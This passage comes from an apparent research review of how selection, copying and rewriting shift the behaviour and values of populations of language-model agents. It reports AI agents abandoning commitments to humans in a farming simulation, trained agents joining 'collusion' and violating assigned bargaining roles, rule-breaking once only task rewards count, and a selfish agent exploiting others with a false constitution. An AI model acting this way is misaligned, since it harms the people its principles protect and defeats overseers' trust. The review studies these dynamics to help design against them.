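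By the Price equation, selection lowers mean accuracy whenever Cov(*w*, accuracy) is negative, where *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves. If *w* falls by *b* for each extra token and depends on nothing else, then

Cov(*w*, accuracy) = −*b* × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

Accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82 among the 1,751 agents in the experiment, so selection on length would also affect accuracy. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the markets had not created it.

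An agent with a calculator could give short, correct answers, so the link between token use and accuracy is not inevitable. The same penalty on tokens would then do little harm. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a trait whose link to token use was already well known. In practice, links that nobody has noticed before a penalty is set are a greater problem.

#### What rewriting does without selection

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points, though nothing rewarded it. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (*p* = 0.117, compared with 0.039 before correction). Answers also grew longer. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting model may have been biased towards more elaborate prompts, which would make agents show more working.

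The figure rose from 37% to 94% under the fines but also reached 67% in the neutral populations, so the remaining gap of 27 points is the clearer evidence of selection. This gap probably understates the effect of the fines, because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral condition, and so had less opportunity for biased rewriting. Under the token charge, selection seems to have overcome the bias, and the figure ended 57 points below that of the neutral populations. Token use did not increase significantly more under the fines than in the neutral condition, so biased rewriting could account for the increase.

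In the neutral condition, random replacement alone eliminated the descendants of about 13 of the 20 founding prompts by the last round. Selection was far more severe under the token charge, where every surviving agent descended from one founder in eight of the ten runs.

The donor game had no such condition. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) uses chains without selection, like those of Perez and colleagues, to study how models rewrite computer programs. The models rewrite a program 300 times in a row, and every valid change is accepted. The experiments use 50 wordings of the instruction.

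### When a rewritten prompt inherits very little

Selection can improve a population's average even if successful agents pass on nothing useful, simply by removing the worst founders. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, divide the change in one generation into three parts:

change in average = share replaced × (gain inherited from successful agents + bias of rewriting + gain from removing weak agents)

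The agents negotiated over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. To produce a child, the researchers gave a model one agent's prompt and some replies by a more successful agent, the donor. The model rewrote the prompt to take on a stated percentage of the donor's behaviour. The researchers then compared how the original agent, the donor and the child behaved in eight scripted situations, and scored the child from 0 (behaves like the original agent) to 1 (behaves like the donor).

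Children made with a request for 30% typically moved only 0.10 further along the scale than children made with a request for 0%. The 0% children still moved 0.30 towards the donor, and rewrites made without showing the model a donor moved 0.39. Most of the apparent inheritance therefore came from paraphrasing.

Over 40 generations, the average score of these populations against fixed opponents still rose from 0.66 to 0.74. None of the three runs passed 0.77, the score of the best founder, so removing weak prompts could explain the rise. Results were better when the model kept the original prompt unchanged and added short rules drawn from the donor's replies. Children then moved 0.33 along the scale, and the average score reached 0.85. In all three of these runs, the final average was higher than the best founder's score.

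The same comparison with the best founder would be useful for the arithmetic market, where Pilgrim and colleagues compared the last generation with the average founder. A single terse founding prompt might have taken over most of the runs that charged for tokens, with later rewriting adding little. The late prompts requiring silence suggest that rewriting added something, but the comparison would show how much.

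### Hundreds of users choosing a model and an attitude

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each send an AI agent to play games on their behalf. Each user picks one of six models and tells it to be either "collective" or "exploitative". As in the 2025 study, the models wrote their strategies in advance. In each generation, every agent plays four games in randomly formed groups. The 64 most successful users keep their choices, and the others copy another user's, favouring users with high payoffs. A tenth of these copies then mutate. A run ends when one choice reaches 75% of the population or after 200 generations.

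The agents play three games, each for 20 rounds:

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone gains 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and those who did not contribute keep an extra unit.
- **Fishery.** Each player takes a small or a large share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the large share, nothing is left to regrow.

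The next table shows the most common choice at the end of each of 100 runs. Welfare is the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the group achieved, so 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Group size | Most common choice | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Exploitative Claude, 100 runs | 20% |
| Public goods | 64 | Exploitative Claude, 100 runs | 12% |
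| Collective risk | 4 | Exploitative Claude, 50; exploitative GPT, 50 | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Exploitative Claude, 100 runs | 20% |
| Fishery | 4 | Collective Gemini, 91; other collective choices, 9 | 73% |
| Fishery | 64 | Exploitative Claude, 98; exploitative Gemini, 2 | 5% |

Claude here means Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT means GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini means Gemini 2.5 Flash. In groups of four, even the most common choice never reached 75% of the population, but in the public goods game with groups of 64, exploitative Claude passed that level after an average of 14 generations.

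Exploitative Claude strategies spread best, doing well by defecting consistently while others contributed. But when Willis and colleagues put only these strategies into a public goods game, the group earned the lowest possible total. Groups of exploitative DeepSeek R1 strategies earned much more because many of them were willing to cooperate, but DeepSeek's exploitative strategies never ranked first.

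#### Why larger groups do worse

A player who contributes one unit to the public goods game gets half a unit back in a group of four, but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. In the fishery, one greedy player in an otherwise restrained group of four cuts the next round's stock to 84% of its full size. In a group of 64, the stock stays above 99%, so the greedy player hardly hurts itself.

Small groups also protect cooperators because chance sometimes places them together. If half the population is collective, one in sixteen random groups of four consists only of collective agents, while an all-collective group of 64 practically never forms. In the fishery, members of a group of four restrained players earn 40 units each over 20 rounds, while members of a group of four greedy players earn 4 each in the first round and nothing afterwards. Users then copy members of the restrained groups, a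 process biologists call group selection.

These results seem to conflict with the cooperative outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the copying rule explains the difference. The number of players in each game is a likelier cause. When Willis and colleagues changed only the group size in the fishery, keeping the population and copying rule the same, the winning attitude reversed. A player with one partner can retaliate against a defector, but retaliation in a group of 64 also hurts the cooperators.

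A later version of the study used newer models and the Fermi rule for copying, and varied some of the settings. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference. When users responded more strongly to payoffs, collective choices generally became rarer. In fisheries with groups of four, however, the stronger response raised welfare, because more users switched to Gemini, whose selfish strategies did well in small groups. The number of users asking for collective behaviour was therefore a misleading measure of welfare in these fisheries.

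Other rules can make selection favour cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) tested mechanisms such as contracts and reputation in populations of mixed language models. With these in place, adapting towards the better-performing agents raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to 90–100%.

### Moving an inherited text to a new setting

The best evidence on whether these texts act like values comes from using the same word in different games. A player who valued the group's welfare should show it in all three games that Willis and colleagues used. But asking for collective rather than exploitative behaviour changed Claude's strategies a great deal in the public goods and collective risk games, and much less in the fishery. It made almost no difference to Mistral 7b's strategies in any game.

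In the later version, Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude. In the fishery, the word "collective" led all three models to write strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". The agents in a population could therefore agree on the word but behave quite differently.

The users in this simulation also copy whatever is most successful. Someone who switches from "collective" to "exploitative" may care about the group as much as before but have found that restraint is less successful. Because the simulation fixes what counts as success, it can model a change in the instructions people give but not a change in what they want.

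The arithmetic prompts have a different limitation, which is that the agents only did arithmetic and the underlying model never changed. According to one late prompt in the market with fines, accuracy "always takes precedence over speed", which sounds like a value. But an agent without the prompt would go back to the model's usual behaviour, unlike the students in the owl experiments, whose weights had changed.

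Pilgrim and colleagues have published their evolved prompts, so other researchers could test them on other tasks. They could give an agent the prompt about accuracy and ask it to summarise a long report in a hurry or check a medical dose. If it took more care than an agent with a founding prompt, the evolved prompt would have some of the generality of a value. If it only wrote out more steps, even when they did not help, selection in the market would have produced a habit that happened to suit multiplication. Experiments in which agents revise written principles of conduct start closer to values, because the principles they pass on are already about what to care about.

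## Whether a costly shared value can survive

Some principles benefit outsiders but slow the growth of the agents that follow them. Selection works against these principles even if every agent copies them perfectly. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines whether such a principle can last, using a game in which AI agents run farms and decide how much of their output to give to humans.

### The farming game

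Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each round, every farm plants a crop and meets a random farm of the other type. If both agree to trade, they can brew beer. Each farm then gives part of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close at the end of the round, and surviving farms that have invested more are more likely to win the vacant ones. Each new farm inherits the winner's constitution, a short list of principles that guide every decision.

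Giving beer away does not help a farm grow. Suppose 99% of farms give away half their beer, 1% keep it all, and every farm trades with every other. The selfish farms expand twice as fast as the others. If 40% of farms change hands each round, as in Chassang's simulation, the selfish share rises from 1% to 1.4% in the first round and passes 50% in the fifteenth.

Gintis relied on competition between groups to explain how costly norms survive, but here that competition would put generosity at a further disadvantage. Human groups whose members help one another can outgrow their rivals. Generous farms help outsiders instead, so a community of them expands more slowly than a selfish one.

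The generous farms do have one defence. No farm can brew alone, so they can refuse to trade with farms that keep everything.

### Chains of enforcement

Chassang first modelled a very large population in which each constitution is a set of rules that trading partners can see:

- Rule 0: give humans part of the beer.
- Rule 1: trade only with farms that follow rule 0.
- Rule 2: trade only with farms that follow rule 1.

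Chassang proved that no finite list of rules, however long, is stable, because no farm checks whether its partners follow the last rule. A farm that drops this rule keeps all its trading partners, so selection does not remove that farm.

Suppose all farms follow rules 0 and 1. Some then drop rule 1 and become plain altruists, since they lose nothing by no longer enforcing. A selfish farm can trade with the altruists but not with the enforcers. If altruists make up 60% of the population, the selfish farm trades 60% of the time and invests all its beer, while the others trade nearly every time but invest only half. The selfish farm therefore expands faster. Adding rule 2 would stop farms from dropping rule 1, but nothing would stop them from dropping rule 2.

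A population of selfish farms, by contrast, is stable, because a lone altruist invests half as much as its neighbours and a lone enforcer has nobody to trade with.

Generous farms can escape this problem by adopting a rule to refuse any partner that lacks any of these rules, including this one. Chassang calls farms with this rule norm enforcers. If they make up 90% of the population and give away half their beer, they complete 90% of their trades and invest the other half, for a score of 0.45. The other farms can trade only among themselves, so they score at most 0.10, even if they give nothing away. At this level of giving, norm enforcers score higher as long as the other farms make up less than a third of the population.

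The idea of enforcing enforcement goes back at least to 1986, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, used the word "metanorm" for a willingness to punish those who fail to enforce a norm. He used a simulation to explore whether norms could last. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and could get the opposite results by running it longer or slightly changing some parameters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents developed metanorms. But when the instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and they punished those who punished cheating.

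### Constant mutation

Norm enforcers have been shown to be stable only against a single small invasion. In a finite population where mutants keep appearing, selfish farms can take over if chance once raises their share above a third. Norm enforcers starting from a selfish population have to get past two-thirds, because they refuse most trades and give away half of what they brew.

Chassang worked out the consequences for a population of *N* farms that contains only norm enforcers and selfish farms, with one farm replaced at a time. If norm enforcers give away a share *s* of their beer, then:

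- a single selfish mutant takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability 1/(2 − *s*)^(*N* − 1);
- a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability [(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)]^(*N* − 1).

When mutations are very rare and equally common in both directions, the population spends almost all its time in one of the two uniform states. The fraction of time it consists of norm enforcers is

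(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)]

For 10 farms sharing half, a selfish mutant takes over with probability (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%, and a norm enforcer with probability (1/3)⁹, or 0.005%. The selfish mutant is 512 times as likely to take over, so the population consists of norm enforcers (1/512)/(1 + 1/512) = 1/513, or about 0.2%, of the time.

Because mutation never stops, the starting population makes no difference to this figure, as a note on *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains.

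The formula describes the very long run but not how long the population takes to reach it. With 100 farms, the probability that a single selfish mutant takes over is about four in a billion billion, so if mutations are rare, a population of norm enforcers would last practically forever. The norm can collapse within a hundred rounds only if mutations are frequent or most of them weaken it. Both were probably true in Chassang's simulation.

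### A hundred farms run by a language model

In the simulation, OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each of three starting constitutions. The altruists' constitution had two principles: to return at least 50% of the beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcers' constitution added a principle to reject any partner not committed to returning at least 40%. The norm enforcers' constitution also required them to reject partners without a selective trading rule like their own.

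The constitutions changed between rounds in two ways. Each had room for ten principles. Each round, there was a 25% chance that the model would fill one randomly chosen slot with a new principle, based only on the farm's latest results. The model then revised every constitution, under instructions to keep existing information and add new observations, such as which seeds gave the best yields. Each farm's constitution was its only memory, so principles about humans competed for space with notes about seeds.

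| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Chassang measures alignment by the share given to humans, which was highest for norm enforcers. But they turned down so many trades that humans received hardly more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers, and chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.86).

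The gains were also temporary. Between rounds 80 and 100, the share was down to about 6% regardless of the farms' starting constitution. The commitment to humans tended to weaken, acquire conditions, or give way to advice on growth and seeds, though few constitutions became purely selfish. Farms were still rejecting many trades at the end, so they kept losing beer to enforcement after most of their generosity had gone.

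It is unclear how much selection contributed to this decline. Random rewriting replaces one of ten principles in a quarter of the constitutions each round, so any given principle has a 2.5% chance of being removed. If nothing restored the original sharing rule, only about 8% of lineages would still have it after 100 rounds, even if generous farms expanded as fast as selfish ones. The enforcers' constitutions also mentioned returning beer to humans in two places, so random rewriting may have taken longer to erase the idea. A neutral condition would separate these effects from selection, but Chassang did not run one.

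When Chassang repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the constitutions ranked in the same order, with shares of 16.9%, 25.2% and 27.1%. Norm enforcers lost much less trade than in the main experiment, completing 84% of their trades compared with 86% for altruists. Their large loss of trade in the main experiment may therefore depend on how a particular model interprets the rules.

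### Pragmatic enforcement

Norm enforcers fare worst when they are a minority, because they give away beer and also refuse most offers to trade. Chassang proposes pragmatic enforcers, which do both only when there are enough of them. In the model, pragmatic farms in a minority trade with everyone and give humans nothing. Once they are a majority, they refuse to trade with outsiders, and at a higher threshold they start giving beer away.

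In one of Chassang's calculations, pragmatic farms stop trading with selfish farms once they make up 50% of the population. They start giving beer away at 85%, and give away half of it from 95%. At 40% of the population, they expand as fast as selfish farms. At 60%, they score 0.60 and selfish farms score 0.40, because each type trades only with its own. At 95%, pragmatic farms still score 0.475 after giving away half their beer, while selfish farms score 0.05.

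Pragmatic farms never do worse than selfish ones, so if chance reduces their numbers, selection does not reduce them further. Chassang proved that with rare, symmetric mutation, a population of any size consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half the time, as long as they don't start giving until they are common enough. If the full gift is half their beer, they must make up at least two-thirds of the population before they start giving.

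In the remaining time, humans may receive nothing. While pragmatic farms are in the minority, they also behave just like selfish ones, much as the two foragers in the coinless valley behave alike. Their commitment to humans survives as a written principle that has no effect until enough other farms share it.

For the simulation, Chassang wrote a less extreme constitution. A farm returned at least 50% of its beer if its partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. The program also showed the farm what share humans had received in the last round. The farm applied all its trading restrictions when that share was above 40%, and below that it required only that a partner return something.

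These farms gave humans 33.0% of their beer, or 4,334 units, about a quarter more than norm enforcers did (*p* ≈ 0.05). Both kinds of farm completed almost the same percentage of trades. Chassang concludes that pragmatic farms were selective at better moments, when refusing a trade did not undermine their own growth. The reports they received each round on how much beer humans were getting may also have helped, by serving as a reminder. Their generosity still declined, but it stayed above that of both other kinds of enforcer throughout.

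This enforcement works only if farms can see one another's principles. A selfish farm with a convincing false constitution could trade with everyone and keep all its beer, so it would spread among norm enforcers as easily as among altruists. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its model Claude, but that outsiders would find it hard to check whether the document governs every important decision. Farms could judge partners by their past choices instead, though Chassang has not tested this. Refusing to trade also works only while production involves many independent agents, because an agent that can make its own beer has no reason to fear a boycott.

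### Service that humans reward

The humans in the farming game have no influence over which farms expand. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled a world in which humans can influence which copies of an AI system survive. The copies share software and hardware, so a single failure can hit them all at once. Humans can then restore some of them, and may favour copies that have served them.

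Suppose a failure disables every copy in 2% of generations, and no copy can recover without help. Serving humans reduces a copy's normal growth by 10%, but humans restore only the copies that served them. The lineage then grows fastest in the long run when 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of its copies serve. As in the lineage that split its choices 80 to 20, the choice that usually yields less growth protects the lineage from a shared disaster.

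This insurance is fragile. If humans restore copies with 90% accuracy, meaning 90% of those that served and 10% of those that did not, the best share of copies that serve falls to about 8%. It falls to zero if accuracy is below about 86%, or if the copies can restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans can, even when humans are perfectly accurate. Rewards in normal times work better. At 90% accuracy, a reward equal to 12.5% of a copy's normal growth would make up for the growth it loses by serving, and selection would favour a lineage in which every copy serves.

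Benefits that reach every lineage have no such effect. If service makes humans richer and they build more computers for all AI systems, the rivals of the lineage that served grow too, without having done the work. Lo and Zhao find a similar weakness among the humans who judge which systems deserve support. Judging takes effort, and people who leave it to others enjoy the same benefits. Selection among humans can therefore remove the careful judges, just as it can remove the last rule in a chain of enforcement, which no other rule protects.

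### Copying peers who profit

Agents can also lose a shared commitment without any of them being replaced, if they copy what they see others do. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether training can prevent this. Eight agents running on the same language model played a game for three rounds. In each round, an agent could take part in a joint action, which the researchers called collusion, or stay out. If enough agents took part, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, those who took part lost 20% and the others lost nothing. All the agents then saw one another's choices and the result. The researchers had trained some versions of the model to stay out.

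When success needed four agents, 76.8% of untrained agents took part at the start, compared with 57.1% of agents trained by one method and 35.7% of those trained by another. Participation then rose over the rounds, even among trained agents, and it also rose when success needed only two agents. When success needed six or eight, early attempts failed and participation fell, often to almost zero. The number of agents required affected participation much more than the size of the reward did.

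In one run with trained agents, five of the eight took part in the action in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The late joiners were probably not copying a more profitable choice, because those who stayed out gained just as much from a success. They may have been following the majority, or making sure the action would succeed again.

Han and colleagues interpret the result as agents abandoning their alignment. However, their sample instructions describe the action as investing in a shared pool, tell agents to maximise their capital, and do not forbid investing. The experiment is better evidence that visible success can override a trained habit than that agents will break a rule they understand.

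A bargaining experiment in the same paper gave agents clearer duties. Eight agents negotiated over a number, such as a noise limit, for six rounds. Some were assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it, and a proposal counted as a violation if it did not move the number in the agent's assigned direction. Violations were more common with a seven-to-one split than with nearly equal sides. They became more frequent over the rounds with the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini, but a model trained to keep to its role had few throughout, so training did hold up in this setting.

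Agents can also lose trained behaviour through their own experience. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained a model to use a programming tool on mathematical problems, then gave it easy problems on which using the tool was wasteful. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had dropped from 57.3% to 17.2%. Without the training, the same model's tool use dropped from 45.2% to 24.8%. As in the arithmetic market, however, the experience was only text in the prompt, and the model itself did not change.

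### How long learned conduct lasts

Brennan and colleagues worked out how quickly new rewards can reverse a rule that an agent has learned from experience. Their learner repeatedly meets a situation in which it must break a rule to finish a task. It counts which choice the environment has rewarded, and breaks the rule with probability

(1 + times breaking it was rewarded) / (2 + all times so far)

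After 100 encounters in which humans rewarded keeping the rule, the probability that the agent breaks it is 1/102, or about 1%. Suppose developers then train the agent in an environment that rewards only finished tasks. After 100 encounters there, the probability is 101/202, or one half. The agent is now as likely to break the rule as to keep it, so erasing its disposition took as many rewards as forming it.

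The first violation comes much sooner. The chances of a violation in successive encounters are 1/102, 2/103, 3/104 and so on, so by the twelfth encounter the agent is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once.

| Memory | Encounters that rewarded keeping the rule | New encounters until reversal | First violation likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 10 | 4th |
| Full | 100 | 100 | 12th |
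| Full | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37th |
| Fading | 10 | 5 | 3rd |
| Fading | Unlimited | 7 | 5th |

With a full memory, a hundred times as much experience delays reversal a hundredfold but delays the first violation only about ninefold. The risk per encounter rises roughly in proportion to the number of new encounters, so the accumulated risk rises roughly with the square of that number. When the earlier experience is long, the first violation becomes likely after about √(2 × *n* × ln 2) new encounters, where *n* is the number of earlier encounters that rewarded keeping the rule. Running many copies makes the first violation happen sooner. If 100 copies each face the situation at every encounter, at least one is likely to violate the rule by the fourth, even after 1,000 encounters that rewarded keeping it.

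The learner with a fading memory moves its probability a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment last rewarded. Seven rewards for breaking the rule are enough to reverse any amount of earlier experience. This learner also never settles on a steady mixture of two choices when humans sometimes want one and sometimes the other. But it adapts faster than an agent with a full memory when people change their minds, because the agent with a full memory needs enough new experience to outweigh everything it has seen before.

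Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict which choice the environment would reward. The networks encountered each situation about 139 times under human rewards, then entered an environment that rewarded only the task. One network kept training on examples from its whole history. After 21 new encounters per situation, its rate of breaking rules that humans had always upheld was 12%, close to the counting learner's 13%. Networks that trained only on the latest example broke these rules more than 97% of the time after three or four new encounters per situation. All the networks received only two or three numbers as input. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it.

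### Fixed prohibitions

Designers can instead make the forbidden action unavailable. If they only attach a penalty to it, an agent that values a norm at 1.5 points will still break it for a gain of 2. Brennan and colleagues proved that any policy that weighs the rule against the task's value with fixed weights will almost certainly break the rule once the task is valuable enough, unless the policy ignores the task's value.

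They treat a prohibition as the extreme case of a learner that starts out confident. A cautious learner might begin as if it had already seen humans uphold the rule in 10,000 cases. If it began with infinitely many such cases, it would never break the rule. The table compares these designs over 139 encounters, and its two survival columns are for a deployment of 100 copies. In the first column, humans always uphold the rule, and a single violation shuts down the deployment. In the second, humans want the forbidden action 5% of the time, and each time they do, copies that refuse it are discarded. The deployment ends if every copy refuses.

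| Design | Expected violations by one copy if the rule is right | Survival if the rule is right | Survival if the rule is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with no initial leaning | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| Learner with 10,000 imagined cases | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Learner 99% sure the rule is absolute | 0.010 | 37% | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition works best when designers can be certain of the rule and a single violation would be disastrous. It works badly when the rule is mistaken, because no evidence can change it. The learner that starts 99% sure the rule is absolute drops that belief after one reward for breaking it, and is then as easy to corrupt as the learner with no initial leaning. The learner with 10,000 imagined cases resists much longer. After 100 real encounters that upheld the rule, reversing its disposition would take about 10,100 rewards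 for breaking the rule.

The last column assumes that every copy that refuses an action humans wanted is discarded, which often makes mistaken prohibitions look worse than they would be. In practice, an assistant that wrongly declines a request may annoy a customer without being replaced. Brennan and colleagues show that if refusing copies keep some of their offspring, a learner can obey the rule without exception until the evidence passes a threshold, then start making exceptions. Its first violation is delayed in proportion to its experience, so it gets much of the safety of a prohibition and can still correct a mistake.

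Forbidding agents to revise a rule keeps them from dropping it because of their own experience, but it doesn't protect the rule from competitors who lack it. If Chassang had locked the sharing principle into half of the farms, those farms could not have dropped it, but they would still have expanded half as fast as selfish farms that traded freely, and would soon have become rare. Locking the principle into every farm would work as long as nobody could start a farm without it.

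## Measuring value drift without mistaking something else for it

Chassang could track the decline in the farms' generosity because the simulation began with written constitutions and recorded every gift of beer. In most populations it is harder to tell whether values have changed, and why. To show value drift, researchers have to establish what the agents valued at the start, then measure those values repeatedly without influencing them. To attribute the drift to contact with other agents, they also need comparison agents that had no such contact.

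### What a claim of drift needs

Measuring value drift starts with measuring the value itself, because an agent instructed to hold it may not do so. Later measurements must use the same method. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026), which tracks how a change in one agent's values affects others, uses ten fixed yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values, and a language model scores the answers from 0 to 10. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the score cannot come from a change of subject.

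Measuring an agent can also change it. An agent that sees its earlier answers may repeat them to be consistent, or take them as a hint about what it is supposed to think. Tanaka avoided this in the naming game by asking each agent for a label once per round without letting the answer affect later play.

Asking agents privately also helps distinguish a change in values from conformity. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents went along in conversation with a position that 80% of their group privately opposed, so someone who read only the conversations would have concluded that the group had changed its mind. When asked privately afterwards, the agents underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

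Comparison agents that do not interact are necessary because language models' answers vary even without contact. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports cases in which every answer to a repeated prompt was different at a common randomness setting. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), cloned agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after a simulation, either with interaction or without it. In one scenario, GPT-4.1-mini agents had an average drift score of 0.50 with interaction and 0.39 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). In the other scenario, both groups scored 0.70. Without the comparison group, all of the drift in the interacting agents could have been mistaken for social influence.

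The solitary agents do the same job as the neutral condition in the arithmetic market.

### Personas from the World Values Survey

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, checked the starting point that *ValueFlow* takes for granted. They built 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs and circumstances. Each persona had a short biography and a position on two dimensions:

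- **Traditional to secular-rational**, from religion, family and authority to science and individual choice.
- **Survival to self-expression**, from economic and physical security to tolerance, trust and creativity.

A persona could be at either end of a dimension or in the middle. The researchers also gave each persona a random communication style, which varied in how persuasive and how open to other views it was.

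The personas talked in pairs about subjects related to their occupations, such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. There were 3,895 conversations on 15 topics, and each persona took part in about six. After every conversation, a model summarised what had happened, including any change of stance and the likely effect on the persona's values. The persona received this summary in later conversations. Atif and colleagues ran the whole simulation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B.

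Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each persona's conversations and rated the persona on a five-point scale for each dimension, once using the first two conversations and once using the whole history. Under the strict rule, a persona assigned to the traditional end counted as faithful only if Gemini rated it leaning or strongly traditional. Under the lenient rule, "balanced" also counted.

| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Faithful at the start, lenient | Drifted later, strict | Drifted later, lenient |
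|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Under the strict rule, more than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the outset, while only 2–6% drifted later.

Some of the failures may lie in how the values were expressed. Personas with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of being unfaithful, holding other characteristics equal. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade triggers the model's general habits of argument, which compete with the assigned values. A speaker who wants to win an argument may also choose reasons that appeal to the listener.

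The biographies also seem to have lowered faithfulness. In a smaller run with 82 personas that had values but no demographic details, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o, 68% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of personas, since the 82 were spread evenly over the combinations of values and the full sample was not. Drift rates were slightly higher than in the main run, but only three, four and seven personas drifted.

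### Little drift in a distorted population

The final population looked very different from the one that Atif and colleagues had specified. They assigned 10.3% of personas to be both traditional and survival-minded, but by the end the judge put between 18% and 39% in that group. The share in the middle on both dimensions fell from 19.8% to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. Several combinations that had been rare, such as secular and survival-minded, became more common.

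These changes are compatible with low drift because a persona that starts in the wrong place and stays there counts as stable. Suppose the researchers assign a persona to be traditional and in the middle on survival. The judge calls it traditional and survival-minded after two conversations, and again after six. The persona differs from its assigned profile but has not drifted. This was the most common change in the study, occurring in 13–21% of all personas.

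If the strict drift rates include everyone who changed group after the first two conversations, they set an upper limit on how much of the distortion could have come from drift.

| Model | Growth of the traditional, survival-minded group (points) | Most that later drift could explain | Least that was already there at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9 | 3.9 | 23.0 |
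| Gemma 4 E4B | 28.9 | 6.4 | 22.5 |

Going by the drift rates that Atif and colleagues report, most of the distortion in the personas' values occurred before repeated interaction could have had much effect. A study that compared only the assigned profiles with the final ones would have missed this. It would have found that the security group nearly quadrupled in size with Gemma over about six conversations, and the obvious conclusion would have been that the personas had talked one another into caring more about security. Atif and colleagues come close to this conclusion themselves when they write that repeated interactions "can systematically distort" the distribution of values.

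The right remedy depends on the cause. If conversation had changed the personas, a designer might limit contact or remind agents of their values more often. Neither would help personas that never expressed those values.

The choice of topics may also explain the shift towards survival values. Many topics concerned prices, jobs, benefits and pensions, and the judge's instructions defined survival values in terms of economic security and stability. A persona discussing unemployment benefits will probably talk about economic security even if it cares more about something else. The same shift appeared without the biographies, so demographic stereotypes cannot be the whole cause. Testing the same personas on topics such as art or friendship would show whether the shift comes from the models or from the topics.

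### A language model as judge

Atif and colleagues compared two possible judge models with two human annotators on 40 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.41 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.10. Gemini agreed much better with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so using it as the judge in effect meant adopting one person's view of what counts as expressing a value. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between early failure and later stability.

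That contrast partly depends on how they used the judge. It read a persona's entire history and gave both ratings in a single answer, with the overall rating first. After rating a persona "leaning traditional" overall, a model may be more likely to give the first two conversations the same rating. The overall rating also covered those two conversations, which were about a third of the evidence. Both would make drift look rarer than it was.

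Rating the early and late conversations separately creates the opposite problem, false drift. Suppose no persona changes, but each rating has an independent 5% chance of putting the persona on the wrong side of a dividing line. The two ratings will then disagree for 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of personas, which is more than any drift rate in the main study. Solitary agents would help here too. If the same judge rated them in the same way, they would show about the same amount of false drift, which researchers could subtract.

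### The first two conversations as a baseline

Atif and colleagues took their baseline at the end of each persona's second conversation because a persona had little memory by then. But it had already exchanged arguments with two others and received a summary of the first exchange. Any influence that acted that quickly would count as a failure to express the assigned values rather than as drift. They could instead have measured each persona before it met anyone.

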